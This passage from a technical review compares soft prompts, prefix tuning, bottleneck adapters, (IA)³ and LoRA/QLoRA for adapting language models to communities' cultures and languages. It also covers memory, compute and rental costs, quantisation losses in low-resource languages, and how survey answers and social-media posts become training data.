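Soft prompts also worked better on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks, against 54.3 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was ahead on two of the six new datasets, by less than two points. Soft prompts may generalise better because such a small module cannot memorise much of its training data, which may also make them suitable for small cultural datasets.

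The drawback of a soft prompt is that nobody can read it. Lester and colleagues found that the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector formed related clusters, such as variants of "technology", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. Members of a community therefore can't check a soft prompt for stereotypes as they could a written persona prompt, and can only check the model's answers.

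### Trained vectors at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives every layer its own trained vectors. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and returns a weighted average of their values. A prefix of length n adds n trained keys and n trained values to each layer, as if n extra tokens came before the text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its keys and values are 1,024 wide, so a prefix of length 20 has 20 × 2 × 32 × 1,024 = 1,310,720 parameters.

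The attention formula shows what a prefix can do. If a token gives a share λ of its attention to the prefix, it receives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Attn}(\text{text}) + \lambda\,\text{Attn}(\text{prefix})$$

Within one layer, a prefix can add information to a token, but it cannot change how the token divides its remaining attention among the words of the text. LoRA can change this division by changing the query and key matrices. A soft prompt is even more limited than a prefix. In a model like Llama, where tokens attend only to earlier tokens, a soft prompt at the start also produces a fixed set of keys and values in each layer, but training cannot choose them separately.

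Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through a helper network, which they discarded after training. When they trained about 0.1% of the parameters, GPT-2 described data tables about as well as it did after full fine-tuning, and better when there were few training examples. On news summaries with BART, prefix tuning did somewhat worse than full fine-tuning. They also suggested giving each user a prefix trained only on that user's data. One batch can include several users' prefixes.

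*P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same design works for smaller models and harder comprehension tasks while training 0.1% to 3% of the parameters. On yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa-large scored 62.3% with vectors at the input only, 84.8% with vectors at every layer and 86.9% with full fine-tuning. When only some layers had vectors, choosing later layers worked better, probably because they affect the output more directly.

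### Bottleneck layers and rescaling

Bottleneck adapters are older than LoRA. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) inserts them after the attention and MLP blocks of each layer. Each one squeezes the layer's d numbers down to m, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d and adds it to what came in:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

With m = 16, an adapter's two matrices have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. Two adapters in each of 32 layers have 8,388,608 in total, not counting small bias terms and the layer-normalisation parameters that the method also trains. LoRA has the same narrow middle but no nonlinearity f, so an operator can multiply its two matrices into one and add the result to W. A bottleneck adapter cannot be merged this way, so it adds an extra step for every token.

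The smallest change inside the layers is to rescale existing activations. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) does this with (IA)³, which uses three trained vectors per layer to multiply the keys, the values and the MLP's inner activations. *PEFT-Ref* (2023) notes that all the factors start at one, which leaves the model unchanged at first, much as LoRA starts B at zero. Across 32 layers, this adds 32 × (1,024 + 1,024 + 14,336) = 524,288 trained parameters. Multiplying a matrix's output by fixed factors is the same as scaling its rows, so an operator can merge these vectors into the weights too. The vectors can strengthen or weaken a feature but not combine features in a new way, so (IA)³ depends even more than LoRA on what the base model has already learned about a community.

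### Soft prompts for four countries

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, fitted soft prompts to Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. Their target was the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM13), a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions on values with five-point answers, and published formulas turn a country's mean answers into six indices. For example, power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, is

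$$\text{PDI} = 35(\mu_7 - \mu_2) + 25(\mu_{20} - \mu_{23}) + C$$

where μ₇ is the mean answer to question 7 and C is a constant. The loss is the average absolute difference between the model's six indices and the country's.

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the vectors change. Here the model picks a whole number for each question, so a tiny change to the prompt usually alters no answer, and the loss stays constant until an answer changes. SFT has no target answers to train on either, because the target is six national scores rather than an answer to each question. The formulas themselves are smooth, and replacing each chosen answer with the model's probability-weighted average answer would give a usable gradient. Masoud and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call such objectives inherently non-differentiable.

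They searched without gradients instead, using differential evolution. The algorithm keeps a small population of candidate prompts, each ten vectors long, which start from words such as "culture" and "collectivistic". For each candidate x, it computes a mutant

$$v = x + \beta\,(x_{\text{best}} - x + b - c)$$

where b and c are two other candidates drawn at random and β sets the step size. It then mixes the numbers in v with those in x, and the mixture replaces x if its loss is lower. A run took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, on average.

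The study compared the soft prompts with a persona prompt and a prompt containing two example statements about the country. GPT-4 wrote the statements, one of which is that people in China often put group harmony before individual needs. The table gives the average error over the four countries, on the VSM13 and on World Values Survey questions that the search had not used.

| Model | VSM13: persona | VSM13: examples | VSM13: soft prompt | WVS: persona | WVS: examples | WVS: soft prompt |
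|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.3 | 30.8 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 18.2 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 19.2 | 18.2 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

Soft prompts roughly halved the VSM13 error, but this was measured on the same 24 questions that the search used to optimise them. Moving one answer by one point changes the loss by up to 4.2 to 6.7, so the average gain of 11 points could come from as few as two or three answers. The VSM13 figures for India with Llama-3.1-8B are also doubtful because they are identical to China's. An earlier version of the study gave India an error of 17.0 without the soft prompt and 9.7 with it, so the soft prompt probably did reduce the error.

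The World Values Survey is the fairer test. Soft prompts beat the persona prompt in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and country, but the two example statements beat the soft prompts in nine. The average error over all 16 was 5.0 for soft prompts and 5.1 for the examples, so the soft prompts did only about as well as two sentences of text, despite taking a day of computation.

Better results on values did not always come with better results on cultural knowledge. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts, soft prompts scored below the persona prompt in seven of the twelve model-country combinations for the three larger models. DeepSeek 1.5B improved for all four countries, including from 18% to 47% on China, though part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

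Three OpenAI models judged answers to open questions and chose the soft-prompted model's answers more often than the base model's in 13 of 16 combinations. But models with a Western lean are questionable judges of what suits Saudi Arabia. The model with the Saudi prompt, when asked who it was, said it was a devout Muslim, born in Mecca and descended from the Prophet Muhammad, which is closer to a stereotype than to an average citizen. The model with the Indian prompt chose option 1 when asked whether it was individualistic or collectivistic, and chose option 1 again after the options were swapped, which reversed its answer.

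Fitting the VSM13 survey more closely made the replies worse in at least one case. In Masoud and colleagues' search over settings, the judges gave the setting with the lowest survey error (12.5) a score of 10, while the other settings scored between 62 and 80.

### Soft prompts for everyday knowledge

Gradient descent works normally when each question has a right answer. Le Bellier's *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues* (2026) trained OLMo-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from the BLEnD dataset about daily life in six countries, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. No question template appeared in both the training and test data.

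| Accuracy (%) | Spain | Mexico | China | South Korea | Iran | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 74.2 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 82.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 |

The largest gains were mostly for countries about which the model had the least knowledge. Prompt tuning trained 0.001% of the parameters and prefix tuning 0.984%, but their results differed by less than the spread between repeated runs, which was typically four to seven points. The 0.984% figure also overstates the size of the prefix, because nearly all of those parameters belong to a helper network that is discarded after training. The remaining prefix has about a million parameters, or 0.015% of the model.

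Some of the gain may come from practice with the question format. To check, Le Bellier trained soft prompts on the same kind of questions with the country's name removed, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. But without a country the questions have no right answer, so this training mostly taught the model to guess, and the result does not rule out a format effect.

### Separate adapters for language and task

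A developer can train separate modules for a community's language and its opinions, which require different data. *small Models, BIG Impact* (2025) traces this idea to MAD-X, a 2020 framework with language adapters and task adapters. The developer first trains a language adapter on unlabelled text, then freezes it and trains a task adapter on top with labelled examples. To move the task to another language, the developer replaces the language adapter and keeps the task adapter. In principle, Hausa speakers in Nigeria and Niger could share a language adapter but have separate adapters trained on each group's survey answers.

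*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Culturally-Aligned Adapters* (Oluwagbenga and Itanyi, 2026) presents CulturalAdapt, a system that adds LoRA modules to language adapters. The language part handles tone, diacritics, word structure and switching languages mid-sentence, while separate fine-tuning handles the task. The system trains 2.1% of the parameters and needs 3.4 times less peak GPU memory than full fine-tuning.

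It scored 77.3 on recognising names (MasakhaNER 2.0), 79.0 on sentiment analysis (NaijaSenti) and 84.1 on transferring sentiment analysis to another language (AfriSenti). These are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and weight every category equally. Lacuna Fund's *2020 Awards* describes MasakhaNER 2.0 as sentences in 20 African languages in which people have marked the names. NaijaSenti includes 30,000 labelled tweets in Hausa, according to Jibrin (2026).

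The CulturalAdapt scores measure language ability, despite the system's name. A model can find every place name in a Yoruba sentence, or tell that a tweet is angry, without knowing how Yoruba speakers think children should treat their elders. Classifying sentiment draws on some cultural knowledge, such as what counts as an insult, but the score does not measure that knowledge separately. For this reason, *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions about African cultures written by native speakers, tests language ability separately. CulturalAdapt is good evidence that small modules can adapt a model to Nigerian languages, but it does not yet show whether they can adapt one to Nigerian values.

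### Choosing between the modules

| Module in Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters | Can merge into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | No |
| Rescaling vectors | 524,288 | Yes |
| Prefix, length 20 | 1,310,720 | No |
| Bottleneck adapters, width 16 | 8,388,608 | No |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 41,943,040 | Yes |

At 16 bits per parameter, the soft prompt takes up 164 kilobytes and the LoRA adapter 84 megabytes. Both are tiny compared with the 16-gigabyte model, so storage matters only to an operator serving thousands of communities.

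The methods differ more in the computation they add when the model runs. A soft prompt takes up part of the context, the limited length of text the model can process, and every later token has to attend to it. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) identifies this overhead as the method's main drawback. Twenty vectors add a negligible amount to a long conversation but could lengthen a 40-token survey question by half. A written persona prompt adds the same kind of overhead and is often longer.

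For a model that serves a single community, a merged LoRA adapter is a better choice than a soft prompt because it takes up no space in the context window and adds no computation. An operator who serves many communities from one copy of the model cannot merge the adapters into its weights. In that case a soft prompt is simpler to run because it requires no change to the model's layers.

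## Memory, time and money needed to train an adapter

Training even a very small adapter requires a graphics processor (GPU) that can hold the whole base model, because each training step runs text through all the frozen weights. Memory therefore limits which GPUs a community can use, while most of the bill depends on how long training takes. The memory figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B with a rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices, unless another model is named.

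### Weights, gradients and optimiser

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* is one of several papers that count the bytes needed for full fine-tuning. For N parameters, *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) gives

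$$2N + 2N + 4N + 8N = 16N$$

Training all of a model's weights with Adam requires memory for the 16-bit weights, their 16-bit gradients, a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two 32-bit averages. This takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is too much for one 80 GB data-centre GPU. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves the 32-bit copy out of its count and gets 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB.

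With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and optimiser averages. Its 42 million parameters take 16 bytes each, or 0.7 GB in total. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or about half a byte when stored in 4 bits.

| Method | Frozen weights | Trained parameters, gradients and optimiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | 16.7 GB |
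| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 4.1 GB | 0.7 GB | 4.8 GB |

The last total is a little low, because training software usually leaves the embedding table and the output matrix in 16 bits. In this model those two hold about a billion weights, which brings the total to about 6.4 GB. At a high rank such as 256, the adapter and its optimiser state need 10.7 GB, more than the 4-bit model itself.

### Activations and checkpointing

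All these totals exclude the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that the model computes as it processes the text. The training program stores them because it needs them to calculate the gradients. Freezing the weights removes only part of this memory use, since the error signal must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones.

Activation memory grows with the number and width of the layers and with the number of tokens in a batch, which is the batch size times the sequence length. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA and found that gradients and optimiser states took less than 1 GB, while activations could require up to 64 GB. Vocabulary size matters too, because the model computes a score for every vocabulary entry at each token. Islam (2026),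 in *AQLoRA*, found that Llama-3.2-3B needed 3.8 GiB more memory beyond its weights than Phi-3-mini, mostly because its vocabulary is four times as large. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

A batch of sixteen survey questions with 100 tokens each contains 1,600 tokens, while a batch of sixteen forum threads with 4,000 tokens each contains 64,000. If the larger batch does not fit in memory, the program can process the threads one at a time, add up their gradients and update the adapter after the sixteenth. This gives the same update as processing them together but needs the activation memory of only one thread.

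Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed for each thread by storing activations only at certain points, such as the start of each layer, and recomputing the rest when they are needed. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* reports that this saves over 80% of activation memory and increases computation by 30%.

The extra computation weighs more heavily on LoRA, as an operation count by Thinking Machines Lab makes clear. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back and N² to find the weight gradients. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its two thin matrices:

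$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} \approx 0.67 \quad \text{for } N = 4096,\ r = 16$$

LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Checkpointing runs the forward pass a second time, which adds N² to both methods and increases the work by a third for full fine-tuning and by about half for LoRA. A project with short survey questions and enough memory should leave checkpointing off.

### Training on 4-bit weights

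*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni et al., 2023) introduced the standard method for training an adapter on a quantised model. The method stores each frozen weight in four bits, so it has to round the weight to one of 16 levels. Before rounding, it splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights and divides every weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that all the results lie between −1 and 1. Without separate blocks, one unusually large weight would squeeze all the others in the matrix into a few levels near zero.

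The 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4) format spaces its levels unevenly. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so NF4 places the levels closer together near zero, where about the same number of weights should fall on each one. The positive level closest to zero is 0.08, while the two highest are 0.72 and 1. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.05 and another is 0.02. Dividing by 0.05 scales the second weight to 0.4, which rounds to the nearest level, 0.44. When the model later uses the weight, it multiplies 0.44 by 0.05 and gets 0.022.

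Each block must also store its scaling constant. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or 500 MB for 8 billion weights. QLoRA quantises these constants as well, storing them in 8 bits with one 32-bit constant for every 256 of them:

$$\frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} \approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight}$$

This cuts the 500 MB to 127 MB.

The 4-bit format is only for storage. Whenever a layer runs, the GPU expands its weights into a 16-bit matrix Ŵ, uses that matrix and then discards it. The layer's output is

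$$y = \hat{W}x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

with A and B in 16 bits throughout. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves it on the same level. This doesn't matter here, since training never changes the rounded weights. The backward pass multiplies the error by the transpose of Ŵ to reach earlier layers, and it computes parameter gradients only for A and B.

The method also includes paged optimisers, which move Adam's averages to the computer's main memory when a long example fills the GPU's memory. Dettmers and colleagues used these measures to reduce the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB.

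### What quantisation costs

Quantisation saves memory but slows training because the GPU has to expand the weights at every step. In Islam's tests on five models with up to 7 billion parameters, LoRA on 16-bit weights ran 17% to 42% faster than QLoRA.

Storing the base model's weights in 4 bits causes only a small loss of quality in English. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes on two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Average accuracy was 53.0% with 16-bit weights and 53.1% with NF4, a 4-bit format. Islam trained Qwen2.5-7B on commonsense questions and measured 89.0% accuracy with 16-bit weights, using 19.06 GiB of memory at peak, and 88.8% with QLoRA, using 10.04 GiB. For Qwen2.5-14B, the 16-bit weights alone took 27.5 GiB, too much for a 24 GB consumer card, while QLoRA needed 12.4 GiB in total.

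Quantization does more harm in other languages, which matter more for cultural work. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that 4-bit models generally translate reliably, but that some low-resource languages lose more than 10 points on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. Llama-3.1-8B's score for translating English into Bengali fell from 75.6 to 75.1 at 4 bits and to 44.9 at 2 bits, while its score for French at 2 bits was still 73.8. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages. Performance fell most in low-resource languages and some non-Latin scripts, to the point where models failed to produce valid answers.

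These studies measured quantised models without further training, but an adapter can repair some of the damage. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantised two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits, which raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. A rank-2 LoRA correction for each language reversed 70–83% of the perplexity increase in non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test. An improvement in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the model has regained its knowledge.

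Four-bit training looks safe for survey answers in English, but none of these tests measured opinions, so they don't show whether rounding changes a model's survey answers. For a language with little text on the web, a team should first compare the 16-bit and 4-bit base models in that language.

### From hours to dollars

The operation count gives a rough training time. For each token, LoRA uses about two multiply-and-add steps per weight, or four operations. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 32 billion operations per token. Three passes through 10,000 survey questions of 100 tokens each come to 3 million tokens. An A100, an older data-centre GPU, can do about 100 trillion useful operations a second at a third of its peak speed, so the run should take about 16 minutes. Padding, which fills out short examples to match the longest in the batch, can lengthen the run. In one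 of Islam's tests, grouping examples of similar length cut the share of padding from 39.8% to 3.7%.

Reported training times vary mainly with the number of examples and passes through the data. An adapter trained on World Values Survey answers took 14 minutes. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) needed about three hours per adapter on one A100, with 16,000 survey-style examples, up to ten passes and a rank of 256. Each adapter lowers a model's rating of one of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition, so it doesn't represent a community, but the training is similar. The researchers also report a total of around 60 GPU-hours for all ten values, or six per adapter, so a cautious budget would allow six hours rather than three.

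The table converts hours into costs using prices from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected offers from two rental markets on 14 November 2026. An 80 GB A100 cost from $1.39 an hour, and a 24 GB RTX 3090, an older consumer card, typically cost $0.20 an hour.

| Trained module | GPU | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA for one value, 7–8 billion parameters (Nie and colleagues) | A100, 80 GB | about 3 hours | $4 |
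| Soft prompt for one country (Masoud and colleagues) | A100 | about 24 hours | $33 |
| LoRA correction for one language, 3 billion parameters (Thomas) | one GPU | under 20 minutes | under $0.50 at the A100 price |
| QLoRA chat adapter, 33 billion parameters (Dettmers and colleagues) | 24 GB consumer card | under 12 hours | under $2.40 |

The soft prompt is the smallest module in the table but the most expensive to train, because Masoud and colleagues optimized it without gradients.

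Among newer cards, the 32 GB RTX 5090 typically rented for $0.67 an hour. It has room for LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, which is a tight fit on a 24 GB card. For the faster H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) contrasts the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, a difference of $2.37 over a three-hour run. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that prices were coming down.

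Training a usable adapter takes more than one run. Trying five learning rates with three repeats each means 15 runs, which would cost about $63 at Nie and colleagues' three hours per run. Doing the same for thirty countries would cost about $1,900. A project can save time by training several adapters at once on one copy of the base model. *PLoRA* (2025) describes a system that does this, adding adapters as long as the base model and all the adapters' parameters, gradients and activations fit in the GPU's memory.

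### Data and evaluation

Paying people to write new training answers costs far more than any of these runs, though a project that uses an existing public survey gets its data almost free. At five minutes per answer and an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a thousand written answers cost $1,250, three hundred times as much as a three-hour run on an A100.

Lower-quality data is not worth the savings. Dettmers and colleagues found that training on 9,000 examples from volunteer-written conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples sampled from FLAN v2, a collection of standard language tasks. But FLAN v2 gave better results on the MMLU benchmark, so the right data depends on the adapter's purpose.

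Evaluation needs people as well. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o label the moral dilemmas in their test and paid two annotators to check 290 of them, about a tenth. At three minutes each and the same assumed wage, that check would cost $435, about as much as a hundred of their training runs. Replacing people with a model is cheaper but less reliable. Dettmers and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on individual chatbot answers with the majority verdict of human judges and found agreement of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges of a cultural adapter should also come from the community it is meant to serve, which makes them harder to recruit.

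### Access to the weights

Gradients have to pass through the base model, so an adapter can only be trained where the model's weights are. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen and train an adapter on their own or rented hardware. With a closed model, a community can only use persona prompts unless the company that owns the model offers a training service.

A community can also use a training service instead of running its own GPUs to adapt an open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* describes one such service, Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on models such as Qwen3.5-9B, at rank 32 by default. Before choosing a service, a community should find out whether it can download the finished adapter, how long the provider will keep the base model available, and what happens to the data it uploads. Data handling is a serious concern if the data include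 people's political or religious views.

An adapter is trained for one particular set of weights. It does not fit a model whose matrices have different sizes, and it may work less well on a newer version of the same model even if the sizes match. Moving to a new model therefore means training and evaluating again, though the training data can be reused.

### Many adapters on one server

Answering users' questions can cost more than training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that open-weight models on rented hardware cost between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if the hardware is always busy. A small community's server would be idle most of the day. Renting an A100 for a year at $1.39 an hour costs about $12,000, enough for nearly 3,000 three-hour training runs.

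Communities can avoid most of this cost by sharing a server. Thirty fully fine-tuned copies of the model would take up 480 GB, while one 16-bit base model with thirty rank-16 adapters takes up 18.5 GB. An 80 GB GPU can hold the base model and all thirty adapters, leaving about 60 GB for users' conversations.

The server can also answer users from different communities in the same batch. At each matrix, it computes Wx for all the requests together, since they share W, and then adds the correction from each request's adapter. Generating text is often slow because the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each new token. In a shared batch, it reads W once for all the requests. The corrections add less than 1% to the multiplications for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, though handling many small matrices causes some further delay. According to Thinking Machines Lab, two widely used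 serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, support this feature. Each request must specify its adapter, or a router must choose one.

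## Turning surveys, community writing and ratings into training data

Most records of a community's views must be converted into training examples before an adapter can learn from them. SFT needs a prompt and a target answer, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training on raw text needs only the text. Whoever converts the records decides whose views and whose wording the adapter is trained on.

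### Survey answers

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for training on the World Values Survey (WVS). It uses 50 of the survey's questions, on subjects including gender roles, migration and elections, and defines nine cultures by language. Jordan and Iraq together represent Arabic culture, Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish culture, and a single country represents each of the other seven.

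Each record in the survey data describes one person as a row of numbers. For a woman in Jordan, a 1 in one column may mean she strongly agrees that "on the whole, men make better political leaders than women do". In the training set, this becomes a prompt asking for an answer from 1 to 4 to the same statement, followed by one target answer for the whole culture. Li and colleagues give "strongly agree" as the Arabic target and "disagree" as the American one. The training example omits the woman's age, religion and city, as well as the answers of people who disagreed with her.

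The target is an average, which can misrepresent a divided country. If half the respondents choose 1 ("strongly agree") and half choose 3 ("disagree"), the average is 2 ("agree"), which nobody chose. A minority of 5% can move the average on a four-point scale by at most 0.15, seldom enough to change the rounded answer. Li and colleagues checked by hand that the countries they merged gave similar answers, but that check does not detect disagreement within a country. The survey file still contains the full spread of answers, so a project can avoid this loss by converting the answers differently.

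Fifty examples are very few, so the team used GPT-4 to generate more. GPT-4 paraphrased each question, and a filter kept five paraphrases per question whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original's. GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for some of the words, which gave two versions of each paraphrase and 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples. Each new example keeps the original question's answer.

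Keeping the training target for a reworded question is only safe if the meaning stays the same. Fifty people with a strong background in English compared 100 of the new questions with their originals and rated the similarity 4.6 out of 5 on average. But one of the published examples rewords the goal of making one's parents proud as "to bring vanity to my parents". Someone who strongly agreed with the original would be unlikely to agree with the new version, yet both have the same training target.

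Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for about $6 per culture. They tested it on 59 datasets, mostly for detecting offensive language, hate speech and similar content, and its average score was 8.1% higher than the original GPT-3.5's. Adding 1,000 generated examples instead of 500 lowered the results on every task. The gain with Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, was 2.17%.

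The training text was in English. When the team translated it into each culture's language, the results got worse, which they attributed to the model's stronger English. But the comparison is not quite fair to the local languages. Jordanian respondents heard the questions in Arabic, while the model was trained on a translation of an English paraphrase. The survey's own Arabic questionnaire would make a better test.

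Reformatting survey questions can also remove whole topics. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024) used WVS questions in fill-in-the-blank form and left out two of the survey's 13 categories, economic values and post-materialism, because their questions did not fit that format.

### Why survey answers alone blurred the cultures

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether such training makes a model reflect one culture rather than another. They reused the CultureLLM survey data, added Greek culture to the original nine, and trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each culture. They ran every adapter on the test texts of all ten cultures, 68,607 texts in total. Most of the tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive or hateful.

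An adapter that has learned its own culture should do better on that culture's texts than the other nine adapters do. The study measures this with a distinctiveness score:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

$M_{j,i}$ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best of the ten adapters scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. An average of 1 means that every culture's own adapter scores best on its texts.

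With survey answers alone, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76. Of the ten adapters, the Spanish one performed best on texts from eight cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and Turkish. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter reached only 42% of the Spanish adapter's score.

The adapters seem to have learned mainly how to answer in the requested format. The share of unusable replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but the average F1 score did not rise. A single adapter trained on all ten cultures' answers did better than the separate ones, which also suggests that practice at answering helped more than training on the right country's opinions.

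A likely reason is that the ten training sets contain identically worded questions and differ only in a short answer. Adilazuarda and colleagues also found that most cultures overlapped in embeddings of the survey data. However, the other texts they tried overlapped as well, so they concluded that overlap was not the main cause.

Survey training also changed scores on the MMLU exam, although the survey contains no biology or mathematics. The instruction-tuned Llama's average fell from 45.4 to 42.8, ranging from 40.1 with the Portuguese adapter to 46.1 with the Greek one. The version without instruction tuning scored 35.1 before survey training, 19.7 with the Turkish adapter and 48.7 with the Bengali one, and these changes are too large to reflect anything about either country.

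The team then added Wikipedia articles on each culture's history and customs, and NormAd, a dataset of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. In a British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and, when she arrives, asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time. The question is whether she behaved acceptably. To make each training example, the team combined the country's name, some background on its etiquette, a rule of thumb, the story and an explanation into a single text.

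Each cell in the table gives distinctiveness, F1 on the cultural texts and F1 on MMLU, in that order. All three models are instruction-tuned.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 30.0 / 45.4 | – / 40.4 / – | – / 49.1 / – |
| WVS | 0.76 / 29.6 / 42.8 | 0.81 / 39.2 / 45.3 | 0.92 / 48.1 / 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 / 35.4 / 26.3 | 0.83 / 36.7 / 8.2 | 0.89 / 44.2 / 58.3 |
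| NormAd | 0.85 / 38.4 / 19.6 | 0.79 / 37.1 / 8.1 | 0.91 / 48.3 / 65.6 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 / 49.0 | 0.80 / 37.3 / 47.1 | 0.90 / 46.0 / 68.2 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 / 50.4 | 0.83 / 40.0 / 55.2 | 0.94 / 47.7 / 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 / 52.6 | 0.73 / 37.9 / 64.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 / 67.3 |

Adding NormAd to the survey answers raised distinctiveness in all three models, but the change was large only in Llama. Llama also gained 11 points on the cultural texts and ended above its untrained MMLU score. Gemma and Qwen did no better on the cultural texts than without training. Adding Wikipedia to the survey answers slightly lowered distinctiveness in Gemma and Qwen, so the study's conclusion that narratives consistently help holds for NormAd but not for Wikipedia.

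After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave unusable replies to 72.3% of the MMLU questions and Gemma to 82.7%, probably because they had been fine-tuned only on narrative text and no longer answered multiple-choice questions properly. Their very low MMLU scores therefore do not mean that they had forgotten facts. Adding survey data reduced the unusable replies to zero. The survey data seems to give the models practice with the answer format, while the stories provide more of the information that distinguishes one culture from another.

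None of these tests included opinion questions, so they do not show how well the adapters reproduce survey answers. People also behave differently from what they tell interviewers, which is why the study added stories.

### A community's own writing

Other projects train on what members of a community have posted online. An early example, *COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), trained one model on tweets by American Democrats and another on tweets by Republicans. It used full fine-tuning on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters.

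To assign users to parties, the team sampled 1,074,650 active American Twitter users and looked at which politicians they followed. It counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. These rules gave 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans and excluded the other 76% of users, including everyone who followed politicians from both parties. The two models therefore represent committed partisans who post on Twitter, and probably exaggerate how far apart ordinary voters are.

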